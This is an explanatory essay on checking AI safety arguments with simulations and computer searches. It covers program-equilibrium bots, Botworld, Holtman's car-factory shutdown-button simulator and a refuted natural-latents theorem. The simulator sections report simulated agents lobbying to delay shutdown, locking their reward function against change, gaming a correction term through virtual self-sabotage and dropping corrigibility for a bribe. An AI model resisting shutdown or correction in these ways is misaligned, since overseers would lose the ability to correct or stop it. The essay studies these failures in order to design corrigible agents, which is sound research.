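Some arguments concern agents that predict one another, and an exact planner can't stand in for these agents. To predict a second planner, it would run a copy of that planner, which would run a copy of the first, and so on without end. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this regress by using programs that prove facts about each other's behavior instead of simulating it.

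In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. People often argue from this that rational players who meet only once will both defect. Barasz and colleagues consider players that are programs and can read each other's source code before they move.

The simplest way for a program to cooperate safely is to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, since adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other defect. FairBot, a more flexible program, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

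When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. By this theorem of mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication from FairBot's code alone, so it can also prove P, and the two FairBots cooperate.

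FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, even though FairBot would earn more by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger formal system, that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

A literal search through proofs could take impossibly long, but there is a shortcut, and two of the authors wrote a program that checked the paper's results. The calculation goes level by level. A statement counts as provable at one level if it is true at every lower level. At level 0 there are no lower levels, so everything counts as provable. PrudentBot's second proof ignores level 0, because it uses the stronger system. The move on which a row settles is what the first program actually does (C for cooperate, D for defect):

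| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

In the last row, PrudentBot needs until level 2 to take into account that CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot.

The table refutes the claim that programs able to read each other's code must defect in a single round, but it doesn't show that intelligent agents will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues call the setup notably artificial, above all because the exchange of source code is perfectly reliable, and say their theorems show only that such cooperation is possible. The 2016 paper extends the approach to programs with limited resources, and an appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025)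 rederives the FairBot result.

The paper's negative results matter as much as its positive ones for choosing a stand-in for superintelligence. Although a planner can be optimal in its world, no program is optimal against every opponent, because for any program X somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. In a less contrived case, PrudentBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with certain opponents that are slow to commit, as does every program of its type that defects against DefectBot. An argument that begins with "the optimal agent would" may therefore refer to an agent that cannot exist once other agents can read its code. Programs like these are useful for checking claims that some program achieves a result or that none can.

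### Putting the agent inside its world

The planner and AIXI both act on their worlds from outside. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can reach Alexei. But a real AI runs on hardware that people can inspect, alter or switch off.

Soares and colleagues found that one design gave an agent no incentive to preserve its shutdown behavior. Holtman attributes this negative result partly to their model, which placed the utility function outside the world. Nothing could change it there, so the agent had no reason to protect it.

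A version of the two-step machine shows the effect. It gets a reward of 4 in each step, and in the first step it can give up 1 to install a lock that stops anyone from changing its reward function. If the reward function is outside the world, the machine does better without the lock, getting 7.6 instead of 6.6. Now suppose the reward function is part of the world and, without the lock, somebody will replace it after the first step with one that makes the machine sit idle. Judged by the current reward function, going without the lock is then worth only 4, compared with 6.6 for installing it, so the machine installs the lock.

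To calculate this, Holtman's planner treats the reward function as part of the state. It predicts what its successor will do under the successor's reward function, but scores the results by the current one. The rest of the planner, including the search, is outside the state. No part of AIXI is in the environment it models. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that the failures people commonly expect of AIXI when it is part of its own world do occur, mainly for one variant of the agent.

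In 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein built Botworld to put agents fully inside their world. MIRI's *New Report* presents it as a toy environment for studying agents that modify themselves. Botworld is a grid of squares containing robots and items. Each robot carries a small computer whose memory is part of the world and which runs for a fixed number of ticks between grid steps. Robots can inspect each other's programs, overwrite their own, destroy each other and build new robots from parts.

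One Botworld game has two squares. The robot on the right holds a valuable item, which it will carry to the player's square only if the player's robot comes over and an inspection shows that it is running the shortest program that never does anything. An AIXI-like agent might work out that a do-nothing program would win, and imitate it by doing nothing. But the memory of the player's robot would still contain AIXI's code, so the item would stay where it was. A robot that understood its own place in the grid could win by overwriting itself with the do-nothing program, even though the game looks rigged. Barasz and colleagues do show that a game can be rigged against any particular program.

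In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Soares describes a related game about committing to a trade. Readers objected that the problem might lie in how one connects AIXI to the robot, and one of them proposed a version that writes a program for the robot, lets it run and then restores itself from a backup. Soares allowed that some variant might be trained to win, but thought this was a backward way to study self-modification. Soares also argued more generally that no agent inside a universe can have the optimality that AIXI has outside it, because the agent can't hold a perfect model of a universe that includes itself. This limits Holtman's argument too, since running a copy of the world's physics works only for an agent that does its planning outside that world.

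Botworld's robots were too primitive in practice for theorem proving or elaborate planning. Their language has four basic instructions, and a robot that plans ahead would need a description of Botworld's own laws written in it. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that writing one was not trivial, and said they might substitute an easier language for particular problems. *Exploring Botworld* says that their work would mostly describe complex agents playing simple games, and that they had no plans to turn Botworld into "more than an explanatory tool". Botworld specifies the world precisely, but claims about what a very capable agent would do there still rest on informal argument.

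### A language model as the agent

A language model can also play the agent. The simulator describes the current state in words, the model replies with an action, and the simulator computes the next state. Each move requires a full run of the model, which takes far more computation than looking up a stored value.

A language model produces the kind of reply that its training made likely, rather than computing the action with the highest utility. It may ignore the rewards in the description or act differently when somebody rewords them. If it leaves the switch alone, that is weak evidence about the incentives that the reward function creates. If it tampers, it may be repeating an example from its training data, since examples like the coin and the arm have been public for years. Its behavior is more direct evidence for claims about how language models themselves behave, because it is then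 the system that the claim describes.

Unlike a planner, a language model can suggest actions that nobody put on the list. But the simulator has no rule for an unforeseen action, so somebody has to decide what it leads to, and that decision can determine the result. It is safer to have the model only propose actions. The programmer then writes rules for the plausible ones, and an exact planner chooses from the longer list.

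### What makes a stand-in adequate

How much a result says about a superhuman optimizer depends on five conditions:

1. The agent acts optimally in the world it has. If the world is too large for an exact planner, the learner or sampled search that replaces it should first match an exact planner on a smaller version.
2. The action set is rich enough for the disputed behavior to occur. To check this, a tester can temporarily reward the forbidden outcome. If even an exact planner then fails to bring it about, the world probably contains no way to reach it.
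3. The program reports every action that ties for best. If the two-step machine receives 4 for being off and tampering costs nothing, then working normally, jamming the switch and pressing it are all worth 7.6. A program that prints only the first of these makes the machine look well behaved. Holtman's mathematical agent picks one of the tied actions in a way the paper leaves undefined, but the simulator computes all of them.
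4. The agent has an explicit advantage over the simulated humans. It may foresee what they will do, act more often than they can, or shift their decisions by a stated amount, as with Holtman's lobbying parameter. A tester can then vary the advantage and report where the agent's behavior changes.
5. The agent's idealization fits the claim. Omniscience makes for a stricter test of whether an agent has any reason to interfere with its switch. It ruins a test of the claim that an AI will defer to people because it is unsure what they want, since an omniscient agent is never unsure.

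## Building and checking a simulator of a shutdown button

Holtman set out to design an agent that meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a shutdown button, and developed a simulator, a mathematical model of the agent and a set of proofs side by side. The paper first appeared in August 2019 and was revised in April 2020. Holtman found most of the design's flaws in simulation runs, but found one after failing to complete a proof.

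### The car factory

An exact planner runs a car factory for 25 steps. The people in this toy world prefer petrol cars at first. As they learn about the disadvantages they change their minds, and at the end of step 6 they press a button that tells the agent to stop building petrol cars. In each step the agent picks one of five actions:

| Symbol | Action | Reward before the press | Reward after it |
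|---|---|---|---|
| `p` | Build 10 petrol cars | 20 | −20 |
| `e` | Build 10 electric cars | 10 | 10 |
| `>` | Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for a later press | 18 | −18 |
| `<` | Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for an earlier press | 18 | −18 |
| `o` | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

A petrol car is worth 2 before the button press and −2 after it, and an electric car is always worth 1. The discount factor is 0.9. The lobbying power is the number of steps by which one lobbying action moves the press. Holtman uses this single number to represent the agent's intelligence, the loopholes in any rules against lobbying, and the ability of people and their institutions to resist.

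The agent does obey the button, switching to electric cars after people press it because petrol cars then lose money. But it earns 20 in each step before the press and only 10 in each step after, so it gains by delaying the press. With a lobbying power of 1, if the agent lobbies in step 6, it gives up one car, worth 2, and earns 20 instead of 10 in step 7. The extra 10 is worth 9 when discounted to step 6. The same trade is available in every later step, so the agent lobbies from step 6 to step 24 and holds off the press until the factory closes. Its total utility rises from about 140 to about 175.

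These are some of the uncorrected agent's plans:

| Lobbying power | Actions before the press | Press at the end of step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `pppppp` | 6 |
| 0.1 | `ppppp>p` | 7 |
| 0.3 | `ppp>>>>p` | 8 |
| 0.6 | `p`, then `>` 12 times, then `p` | 14 |
| 1 | `p` 5 times, then `>` 19 times, then `p` | 25 |
| 5 | `p`, except for `>` in steps 6, 11, 16 and 21 | never |

### Rounding

The second row looks odd. With a lobbying power of 0.1, one action should move the press by a tenth of a step, but it moves it by a whole step. Discounted to the start of the run, lobbying in step 6 reduces the agent's utility by 1.18, and a whole extra step of petrol cars adds 5.31. A tenth of a step would add only 0.53, so the agent would not lobby if each action moved the press by that much.

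The delay is a full step because the simulator rounds the date of the press up to a whole step. One action moves the date from 6 to 6.1, so people press at the end of step 7. At a lobbying power of 0.3, four actions move the date to 7.2, so people press at the end of step 8. The other plans in the table fit the same rule.

If the simulator rounded down instead, an agent with a lobbying power below one third would not try to delay the press. At 0.3, for example, it would lose 5.57 by using four actions to gain a step worth 5.31. Holtman's remark that the agent will postpone the press if it has "any ability to lobby" therefore depends on the rounding. A stronger lobbyist delays the press under either rule, so the main finding is unaffected.

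A later paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), describes the rule incorrectly. It uses a simplified version of the factory and explains that an agent with a lobbying power of 0.5 needs two actions to move the button press by one step, but in its results an agent with a lobbying power of 0.2 does this with one action.

The 2019 version of the first paper also contained rounding errors that shifted some button presses by a step. In that version, an agent with a lobbying power of 0.4 lobbies from the first step, while in the revised version it spends the first step on normal production. Ordinary computer arithmetic can produce this difference. Ten lobbying actions should move the press from step 6 to exactly step 10. But computers store 0.4 as a binary fraction that is slightly off, so adding it to 6 ten times gives slightly more than 10. Rounding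 up gives 11, and the extra step makes it worthwhile to lobby from the start.

The following program rebuilds the factory from the published description and avoids the problem by using exact fractions:

```python
from fractions import Fraction
from functools import lru_cache

petrol = {"p": 10, "<": 9, ">": 9, "e": 0, "o": 0}
shift = {"<": -1, ">": 1}

def plan(power, corrected=False, steps=25, gamma=0.9):
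    power = Fraction(power)

    @lru_cache(None)
    def best(t, n, pressed):      # steps done, net delays, button state
        if t == steps:
            return 0, ""
        options = []
        for a in petrol:
            reward = petrol[a] * (-2 if pressed else 2) + 10 * (a == "e")
            m = n + shift.get(a, 0)
            press = not pressed and t + 1 >= 6 + power * m
            value, trace = best(t + 1, m, pressed or press)
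            if press and corrected:
                value += 10 * sum(gamma ** k for k in range(steps - t - 1))
            options.append((reward + gamma * value, a + "#" * press + trace))
        return max(options)

    return best(0, 0, False)[1]

print(plan("0.3"))
print(plan("0.3", corrected=True))
```

The first line of output is `ppp>>>>p#` followed by 17 electric steps, with `#` marking the press. The second is `pppppp#` followed by 19. The difference comes from the two lines of code that begin with `if press and corrected`.

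### The correction function

Changing the rewards can stop the lobbying. If an electric car is worth 2 after the press, the agent earns 20 per step both before and after, so it has no reason to lobby. At 2.5, it lobbies for an earlier press. The value has to be exact, and somebody has to set it before switching the agent on. If people chose it only when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about that choice too.

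Holtman credits Armstrong with the way out, which is to have the agent calculate the balance itself at the moment of the press. It then receives a single payment:

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

Here x is the state of the world when people press the button. V_N is the reward the agent could earn from then on if its normal reward function stayed in force permanently, and V_S is what it could earn under the reward function that applies after the press. If people press at the end of step 6, 19 steps remain. V_N is then about 173 and V_S about 86.5, so the payment is about 86.5. The payment and the agent's earnings from electric cars add up to about 173, exactly what it would have earned without the press. The same holds for a press at any other time. The agent still gives up a car when it lobbies, but lobbying no longer gains it any reward.

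With this correction, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterward, at every lobbying power Holtman tried, up to 5.

The coin and arm exploit the fact that Soares and colleagues' payoff depends on what the agent expects given that nobody presses the button. Holtman's correction instead depends on what the agent could have earned if nobody had pressed it, starting from the world as it was at the press, including any gamble the agent had already lost.

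The corrected agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of the button press, and in some corner cases this prediction affects what the agent does. Holtman therefore warns that it is not quite accurate to say the agent believes nobody will ever press the button.

### Reproducing known failures

A new design might behave well in a simulator only because the code has a bug or because the simulated world gives the agent no reason to misbehave. Holtman therefore also ran older designs whose failures were already known. If these failed for the expected reasons, that would be evidence that the code was correct and that the simulated factory could bring out bad behavior.

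The 2015 payoff is an average over the futures in which nobody presses the button, but the simulated agent often knows for certain that people will press it in the next step. There are then no such futures to average over, and the calculation amounts to dividing zero by zero. When Holtman had the simulator substitute zero, the agent lobbied for delay much as the uncorrected one does. No other constant would have restored the balance. Soares and colleagues had already proved that their agent was not fully corrigible, but the failure Holtman found while trying to reproduce theirs was new and had a different cause.

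Holtman then dropped the condition that nobody presses the button. The resulting agent leaves the button alone at lobbying powers of 0.2 and 0.5, but at 1 and above it lobbies for an earlier press, because the calculation starts one step too early and replays the last action before the press. If that action was `<`, it produced 9 petrol cars, which the normal reward function values at 2 each and the other reward function at −2 each. The agent therefore receives an unearned bonus of 4 per car, or 36 in total.

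An ordinary petrol step just before the press leaves a bonus of 40 for the same reason. The agent gets its bonus whenever the press comes, but discounting makes an earlier bonus worth more. At a lobbying power of 1, moving the press from step 6 to step 4 raises the discounted value of a bonus of 40 from about 21 to about 26. The agent loses only about 3.4 by taking the two lobbying actions, so its plan is `p<<p#`.

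The last check was a version of the coin and arm. In step 3 the agent may build a small arm and then gamble that step's production. If it wins, it makes 20 cars. If it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button. The arm costs nothing, and Holtman switched off lobbying to keep the output readable. The three designs gave different results:

| Chance of winning | No correction | 2015 payoff | Holtman's correction |
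|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or 0.4 | no gamble | gambles | no gamble |
| 0.5 | no gamble | gambles | indifferent |
| 0.6 | no gamble | gambles | gambles |
| 0.7 | gambles | gambles | gambles |

The first column of results is easy to check by hand. Measured from step 3, a win adds 20. A loss subtracts 20 in that step and another 24.39 over the next three, because of the early press. The uncorrected agent should gamble only if its chance of winning is above 69 percent, and it does. The agent with the 2015 payoff gambles even when the odds are against it, as Soares and colleagues predicted.

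Holtman's own agent considers only the odds and ignores the arm, so it may cause its own shutdown when the odds are even or better. This would violate the third requirement. Holtman suggests making the arm require a lot of resources to build and allowing the agent to gamble without one. The agent then has no reason to build the arm.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) would not count the arm as a failure, because its definition drops the requirement that an agent never cause a shutdown request. It argues that an agent might do well to encourage shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. This exception is sensible but doesn't really fit the factory, where the agent risks a shutdown over a bet on 20 cars.

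These checks could easily miss a one-step error in the timing of a button press, because the agent would still appear to lobby, just at the wrong moment. Holtman asks for an independent reimplementation of the simulator and its scenarios, but the short program above covers only the first scenario.

### What more actions revealed

The corrected agent passed in a factory with five actions. Holtman then added more actions, usually available only in step 3, and some of these revealed new failures.

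One new action pressed the button and another disabled it for good. The agent avoided either action if it reduced that step's production by even 1 percent, was indifferent if it had no effect on production, and took it if it raised production by 1 percent. The correction removes only the incentive created by the press itself, so the agent still has an incentive to tamper if its normal reward function happens to reward tampering. Holtman proposes making tampering take more effort. For example, the agent could need a steady stream of signed messages from an operations center to keep its normal goal, with silence counting as a press. To disable that button, it would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

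The corrected agent also neglected equipment that it would need after the press. In this run, something in the factory would destroy the ability to build electric cars in step 10 unless the agent prevented it in step 3 by giving up one car. The uncorrected agent did so, but the corrected agent did not, because it plans as if it will go on building petrol cars. After the press, the corrected agent built electric cars for three steps and then stood idle.

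Holtman fixed this with a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever an agent with the post-press goal could earn less than 5 from the current state. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. Holtman also added a sixth requirement to the 2015 list, which is that the agent must maintain whatever it needs for a minimally successful shutdown.

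The same penalty can also make the agent prefer subagents it can stop. In another run, the agent could build a second petrol line under the control of a subagent, either with or without a stop signal, at the same price. Without the penalty, the agent was indifferent between the two, but with it the agent chose the line it could stop, because an unstoppable one would incur a penalty of 20 in every step after the button press. The penalty doesn't cover a subagent that builds only petrol engines, because the reward function counts only finished cars. None of the designs Holtman tried gave the agent any incentive to make that subagent stoppable.

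Holtman also tried applying only 90 percent of the correction. The agent then gave some weight to what would happen after the button press and avoided building the unstoppable line, but it started to lobby a little again.

With the penalty, the agent still ignores the coming button press when it decides whether to invest. If it can stop production for one step to upgrade the line, which doubles its output of petrol cars, it does so even in step 6, just before the press, and never uses the upgrade. Holtman accepts this waste in exchange for corrigibility.

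Other runs tested whether the agent would protect the correction. When it could rewrite its own reward function without penalty, it was indifferent to changes that would not affect its decisions and refused changes that would. But it would remove the correction if an outsider offered a large enough bribe. In Holtman's scenario, a cat appears before step 3 and offers petrol cars in exchange. The agent refused 4 cars but accepted 6, and its uncorrected successor then lobbied to delay the button press.

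Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the number of cars the agent required. It now refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. The increase was exactly 5,000 cars, as expected, since a petrol car is worth 2. But with a large penalty, anyone who makes a barely credible threat to alter the reward function can extort cars from the agent. And no penalty helps against an unstoppable weasel that chews through the wiring. Holtman concludes that no agent can be corrigible in every possible world, so any proof of corrigibility has to restrict what the world may contain.

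### Virtual self-sabotage

The central step of the proof is that when the button is pressed, the agent can expect V_S from its future work and receives a compensating reward of V_N − V_S. These add up to V_N, so before the press the agent should choose the same actions as an agent that will keep its normal goal forever.

The cancellation requires the two V_S terms to be equal, but they describe different agents. The first is the reward the real agent will receive after the press, when its memory still contains the full reward function, including the button and the correction. The second is the reward for an imaginary agent whose memory contains only the post-press reward function. To complete the proof, Holtman had to assume that the world responds to both agents in the same way.

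An agent could make the assumption false by building a device that reads the agent's memory and slows down electric car production if it finds the post-press reward function there. The device interferes only with the imaginary agent, because the real agent's memory contains something else. This makes V_S smaller in the term that the agent subtracts.

Suppose the device would halve production, and people press the button at the end of step 6. The subtracted term falls from about 86 to about 43, and the payment rises from about 86 to about 130. The real factory makes as many cars as before. (A device that halted production altogether would trigger the 10,000 penalty.)

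Holtman added the device to the simulator, and the agent built it. The agent then lobbied to have the button pressed earlier, so that it would collect the larger reward sooner. At a lobbying power of 0.6, it planned to build the device in step 3 and lobby in steps 4 and 5. Holtman calls this behavior virtual self-sabotage.

Nobody had a reason to put such a device in the factory until the proof stalled, and the exact planner could not add one itself. The stalled proof showed which action was missing, and a run with that action added confirmed that the agent would use it.

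One possible fix is to surround the agent's hardware with shielding and noise generators so that no device can read its memory. Holtman finds this unsatisfying because an agent with a flawed model of physics might believe in a detector that couldn't work, and that belief would be enough to change its behavior. The better fix is to redefine the imaginary agents so that their memories contain the same full reward function as the real agent's, while they act on only part of it. A device then has no difference to detect, and the proof needs one assumption instead of three, namely that the agents concerned can always find a best action that leaves their reward function intact.

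### What the proofs cover

Holtman says that the final agent meets all six requirements under stated conditions, but the formal proofs cover only some of them. They show that the agent switches to its post-press goal when people press the button (the first requirement) and that it pursues its normal goal until then, apart from changes caused by the equipment penalty (the fifth). Another proof shows that the agent has a reason to protect its post-press goal.

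The rest depends partly on informal arguments. The agent leaves its button alone as long as its designers make it worse off for tampering and its normal goal gives it no reason to tamper. For subagents such as the engine builder, Holtman assumes that an advanced agent will usually have an incentive to keep control of what it builds, because it can't be sure which subgoals it will have later. This is plausible, but the simulator was meant to test informal arguments like this one. The factory can't test it, because the agent there isn't uncertain about its later subgoals.

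Holtman also assumes that the sensors count cars correctly and leaves aside the possibility that the agent could fool them with objects that only look like cars. It still isn't well understood how the agent behaves after an attacker changes its reward function, and there is no established way to prove that two agents behave almost alike.

### From a button to an input terminal

The July 2020 paper replaces the button with an input terminal through which people can upload a new reward function as often as they like. The agent has a fixed outer reward function that looks up the current upload and adds a balancing payment each time the upload changes. Holtman tested this agent in a simulated factory with three actions, leaving out the options to idle and to lobby for an earlier press. Without the balancing payment, the agent lobbied to delay the update, but adding the payment stopped the lobbying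 at every lobbying power tested.

Two properties replace the list of requirements. First, the agent always takes the same next action as an agent whose current reward function will never change. Holtman proves this for every choice of states, actions, probabilities and discount factor in the model, which no number of simulation runs could do. Second, the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal in future. This second property holds only if the terminal is properly isolated, a condition whose mathematical form Holtman calls "surprisingly difficult to translate back into unambiguous natural language".

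Both properties concern only the agent. If people go back to petrol cars despite the risk to the climate, the agent will not stop them. Holtman also lists failures that the balancing term does not prevent. The agent might take the terminal apart for spare parts, build subagents that have no terminal, give in to blackmail, or dismantle equipment that its current goal doesn't need.

In the revised version of the first paper, Holtman adds that the follow-up work contains a case in which an agent that provably satisfies all six requirements may still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

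The correction makes the agent indifferent to when the button is pressed, but not averse to lobbying. In the original factory, the agent abstains because a lobbying step produces one car fewer. If a lobbying step produced 11 petrol cars instead of 9, the corrected agent would lobby in every step before the press, just to build more cars. The absence of lobbying therefore depends on a number in the table of actions as well as on the correction.

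### Criticism from other researchers

Holtman announced the work in a 2019 forum post, *New paper*, which drew a long exchange with a critic who had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about trained models that end up pursuing goals of their own. The critic objected that the simulations and proofs start from an agent with a known reward function, which developers can't simply install in a neural network. Even if they rewarded the network with the corrected function during training, it might learn something else. The critic did not dispute the simulations or proofs themselves.

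Holtman agreed that training could lose the property and preferred to add the correction to the finished agent, but it was unclear how to do that for a neural network. The critic replied that a finished network might be too opaque to correct, might already have acted dangerously during training, or might learn to disable an added layer. Holtman accepted that training in a real environment rather than a virtual one would require additional safety measures. He disputed the last point because the correction also gives the agent an incentive to preserve it, so an agent that knows how to remove the layer will not want to. This matches the runs in which the agent refused to rewrite its own goals, but in the runs with the cat, a large enough bribe outweighed the incentive.

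The critic also doubted that making an agent indifferent to a button was enough, because the agent could still influence people in other ways to get more reward. Holtman replied in *New paper* that the button has a narrower purpose, which is to let people correct bad influence once they notice it, without the agent fighting back.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) takes a less favorable view of the field's results. According to its abstract, nobody had yet described goals that make an agent corrigible without making it less competitive than other designs. It proposes a different construction, based on predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without penalty. The abstract doesn't single out Holtman's design, but the agent that upgrades its petrol line one step before the button press is certainly less competitive than one that plans for the change.

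## Searching by computer for counterexamples to a theorem

Holtman found one flaw because an attempted proof failed. Proofs that seem to work can also be wrong, and a program can sometimes show this without checking the proof. It needs only the theorem's statement, as long as that statement makes a numerical claim.

Suppose that, according to a theorem, one quantity is never more than 9 times another. To search for a counterexample, a program represents each object the theorem covers as a list of numbers and calculates the ratio of the two quantities. It then changes the numbers a little at a time and keeps the changes that raise the ratio. A ratio above 9 refutes the theorem if the arithmetic is right. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, and the resulting small rounding errors shifted button presses in Holtman's car factory. The last step is therefore to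 recompute the apparent counterexample exactly, or with many more digits.

In October 2025, a computer search for counterexamples refuted a theorem meant to help explain when people and AI systems can share concepts. Both the people who proposed the theorem and those who refuted it had at first mistaken the counterexamples for rounding errors.

### Concepts that two agents can share

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them using different latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe but uses to account for what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, this would guarantee that the AI's model contains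 the person's concept in some form.

The answer depends on two conditions. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent variable is known. Redundancy means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out the latent variable. The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions. Any sizable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one chunk gives almost no further information about a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent, and prove that Alice has the guarantee exactly when her latent variable is natural. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, so it must carry everything they have in common, including Alice's variable.

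Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so the theory has to account for errors. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first. A short Python script checks all of the roughly one million combinations of counts and calculates the remaining uncertainty as 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

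A weaker, "stochastic" form of redundancy requires only that either observable alone reveals as much about the latent variable as both together do. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), a post by Wentworth and Lorell, gave the example of a bathroom where the temperature determines whether the mirror fogs and whether you get goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin. But you still don't know the exact temperature, so the stricter "deterministic" form fails, though it would hold for the variable "warm enough or not".

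Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors of similar size. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but deterministic ones come with the guarantee of translation. The 2025 post announced a proof, after four months of work on little else, and closed a $500 bounty for one.

### The bound of nine

The errors in these theorems are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. If events follow the distribution P and a forecaster uses Q, the divergence measures the average cost of the forecaster's mistake:

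D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P · ln(P / Q)

The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters a great deal. If a coin always lands tails and the forecaster thinks it is fair, the divergence is 0.69. If the coin is fair and the forecaster gives heads a chance of one in a million, the divergence is 6.21.

The proof rested on a smaller theorem, published separately as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). Take a latent variable Λ that satisfies both stochastic redundancy conditions to within ε. This means that a forecaster who predicts Λ from X₁ alone, or from X₂ alone, pays at most ε compared with one who sees both. Now throw Λ away and draw a replacement, Λ′, at random from the distribution that X₂ alone implies. X₁ can't add anything to what X₂ reveals about Λ′, so one of the two errors is now zero. The theorem says that the other error is at most 9ε:

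D(P[X, Λ′] ‖ P[X] · P[Λ′ | X₁]) ≤ 9ε

### Two lamps and a coin

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a case where this error was more than 10ε. The same failure is easy to check by hand in a different example, which has two lamps (X₁ and X₂) and a coin (Λ). Half of the time both lamps are on, and nearly all the rest of the time both are off. One time in a million, lamp 1 is off while lamp 2 is on. Somebody flips the coin if lamp 1 is on and lays it tails up if lamp 1 is off.

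A forecaster who sees lamp 1 learns nothing more about the coin from lamp 2, so one redundancy error is zero. When the lamps differ, the coin is certain to show tails, but a forecaster who sees only lamp 2 treats it as fair. This mistake adds 0.69 to the forecaster's loss and happens one time in a million, so ε is 0.69 millionths.

Lamp 2 now determines whether somebody flips the coin. A forecaster who sees that lamp 1 is off gives heads a chance of one in a million. When the lamps differ, however, the coin is fair and the forecaster's error is 6.21, which adds 6.21 millionths to the overall error. When both lamps are off, the forecaster still gives heads a slight chance, which adds another 0.5 millionths. The new overall error is about 6.71 millionths, or 9.7 times ε.

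The following program calculates the ratio for any distribution over two lamps and a coin, using 60 significant digits:

```python
from collections import defaultdict
from mpmath import mp, mpf, log, nstr

mp.dps = 60

def total(P, keep):                  # sum over the variables not kept
    out = defaultdict(int)
    for cell, p in P.items():
        out[tuple(cell[k] for k in keep)] += p
    return out

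def error(P, i):                     # i = 0 for lamp 1, 1 for lamp 2
    x, xi, xiz = total(P, [0, 1]), total(P, [i]), total(P, [i, 2])
    return sum(p * log(p * xi[c[i],] / (x[c[:2]] * xiz[c[i], c[2]]))
               for c, p in P.items() if p)

def resample(P):                     # redraw the coin from lamp 2 alone
    x, x2, x2z = total(P, [0, 1]), total(P, [1]), total(P, [1, 2])
    return {(a, b, z): p * x2z[b, z] / x2[b,]
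            for (a, b), p in x.items() for z in (0, 1)}

def ratio(P):
    return error(resample(P), 0) / max(error(P, 0), error(P, 1))

for m in ["1e-2", "1e-4", "1e-6", "1e-8"]:
    m = mpf(m)                       # chance that the lamps differ
    P = {(1, 1, 1): mpf("0.25"), (1, 1, 0): mpf("0.25"),
         (0, 1, 0): m, (0, 0, 0): mpf("0.5") - m}
    print(nstr(ratio(P), 3))
```

The four ratios are 3.02, 6.36, 9.69 and 13.0. The ratio rises by about 3.3 each time the mismatch becomes a hundred times rarer, so it has no upper limit and no larger constant can replace the 9. Gillen and Harwood's counterexamples also led, with Lorell's help, to a case where the ratio is unlimited. The theorem assumes that every combination of values is possible. Some combinations are impossible for the lamps, but giving them small enough probabilities satisfies the assumption and changes the ratio as little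 as one likes.

### The faulty step

The proof in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* begins with a correct reduction to the case of small errors. It replaces Λ with a variable that equals Λ with some small probability and is otherwise a constant. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so if the bound holds for tiny errors, it holds for all of them.

Next, the proof replaces the KL divergence with the second-order term of its Taylor expansion, which is twice the sum of the squared differences between √P and √Q. The square root of this term behaves like an ordinary distance, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. Three steps of length at most √ε connect the two ends, so the distance between them is at most 3√ε, and its square is at most 9ε.

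The approximation is accurate only if P/Q is close to 1, and making the probabilities smaller doesn't necessarily bring their ratio closer to 1. Suppose an event has probability 4z under P and z under Q. As z goes to zero, the difference between the probabilities vanishes, but their ratio is still 4. For small z, the true divergence is about 2.55z, while the approximation gives 2z. If the ratio is a million instead of 4, the approximation is too small by a factor of more than 6.

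Gillen and Harwood pointed to a third-order term that never vanishes. One of the theorem's authors replied that the flaw might not be fatal, because the expansion is multiplied by P, which goes to zero. But the second-order term shrinks just as fast as the third, so the third never becomes negligible relative to it. After looking at the code and the mathematics again, Wentworth and Lorell accepted the refutation. They soon estimated a more than 80 percent chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

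### How the error survived

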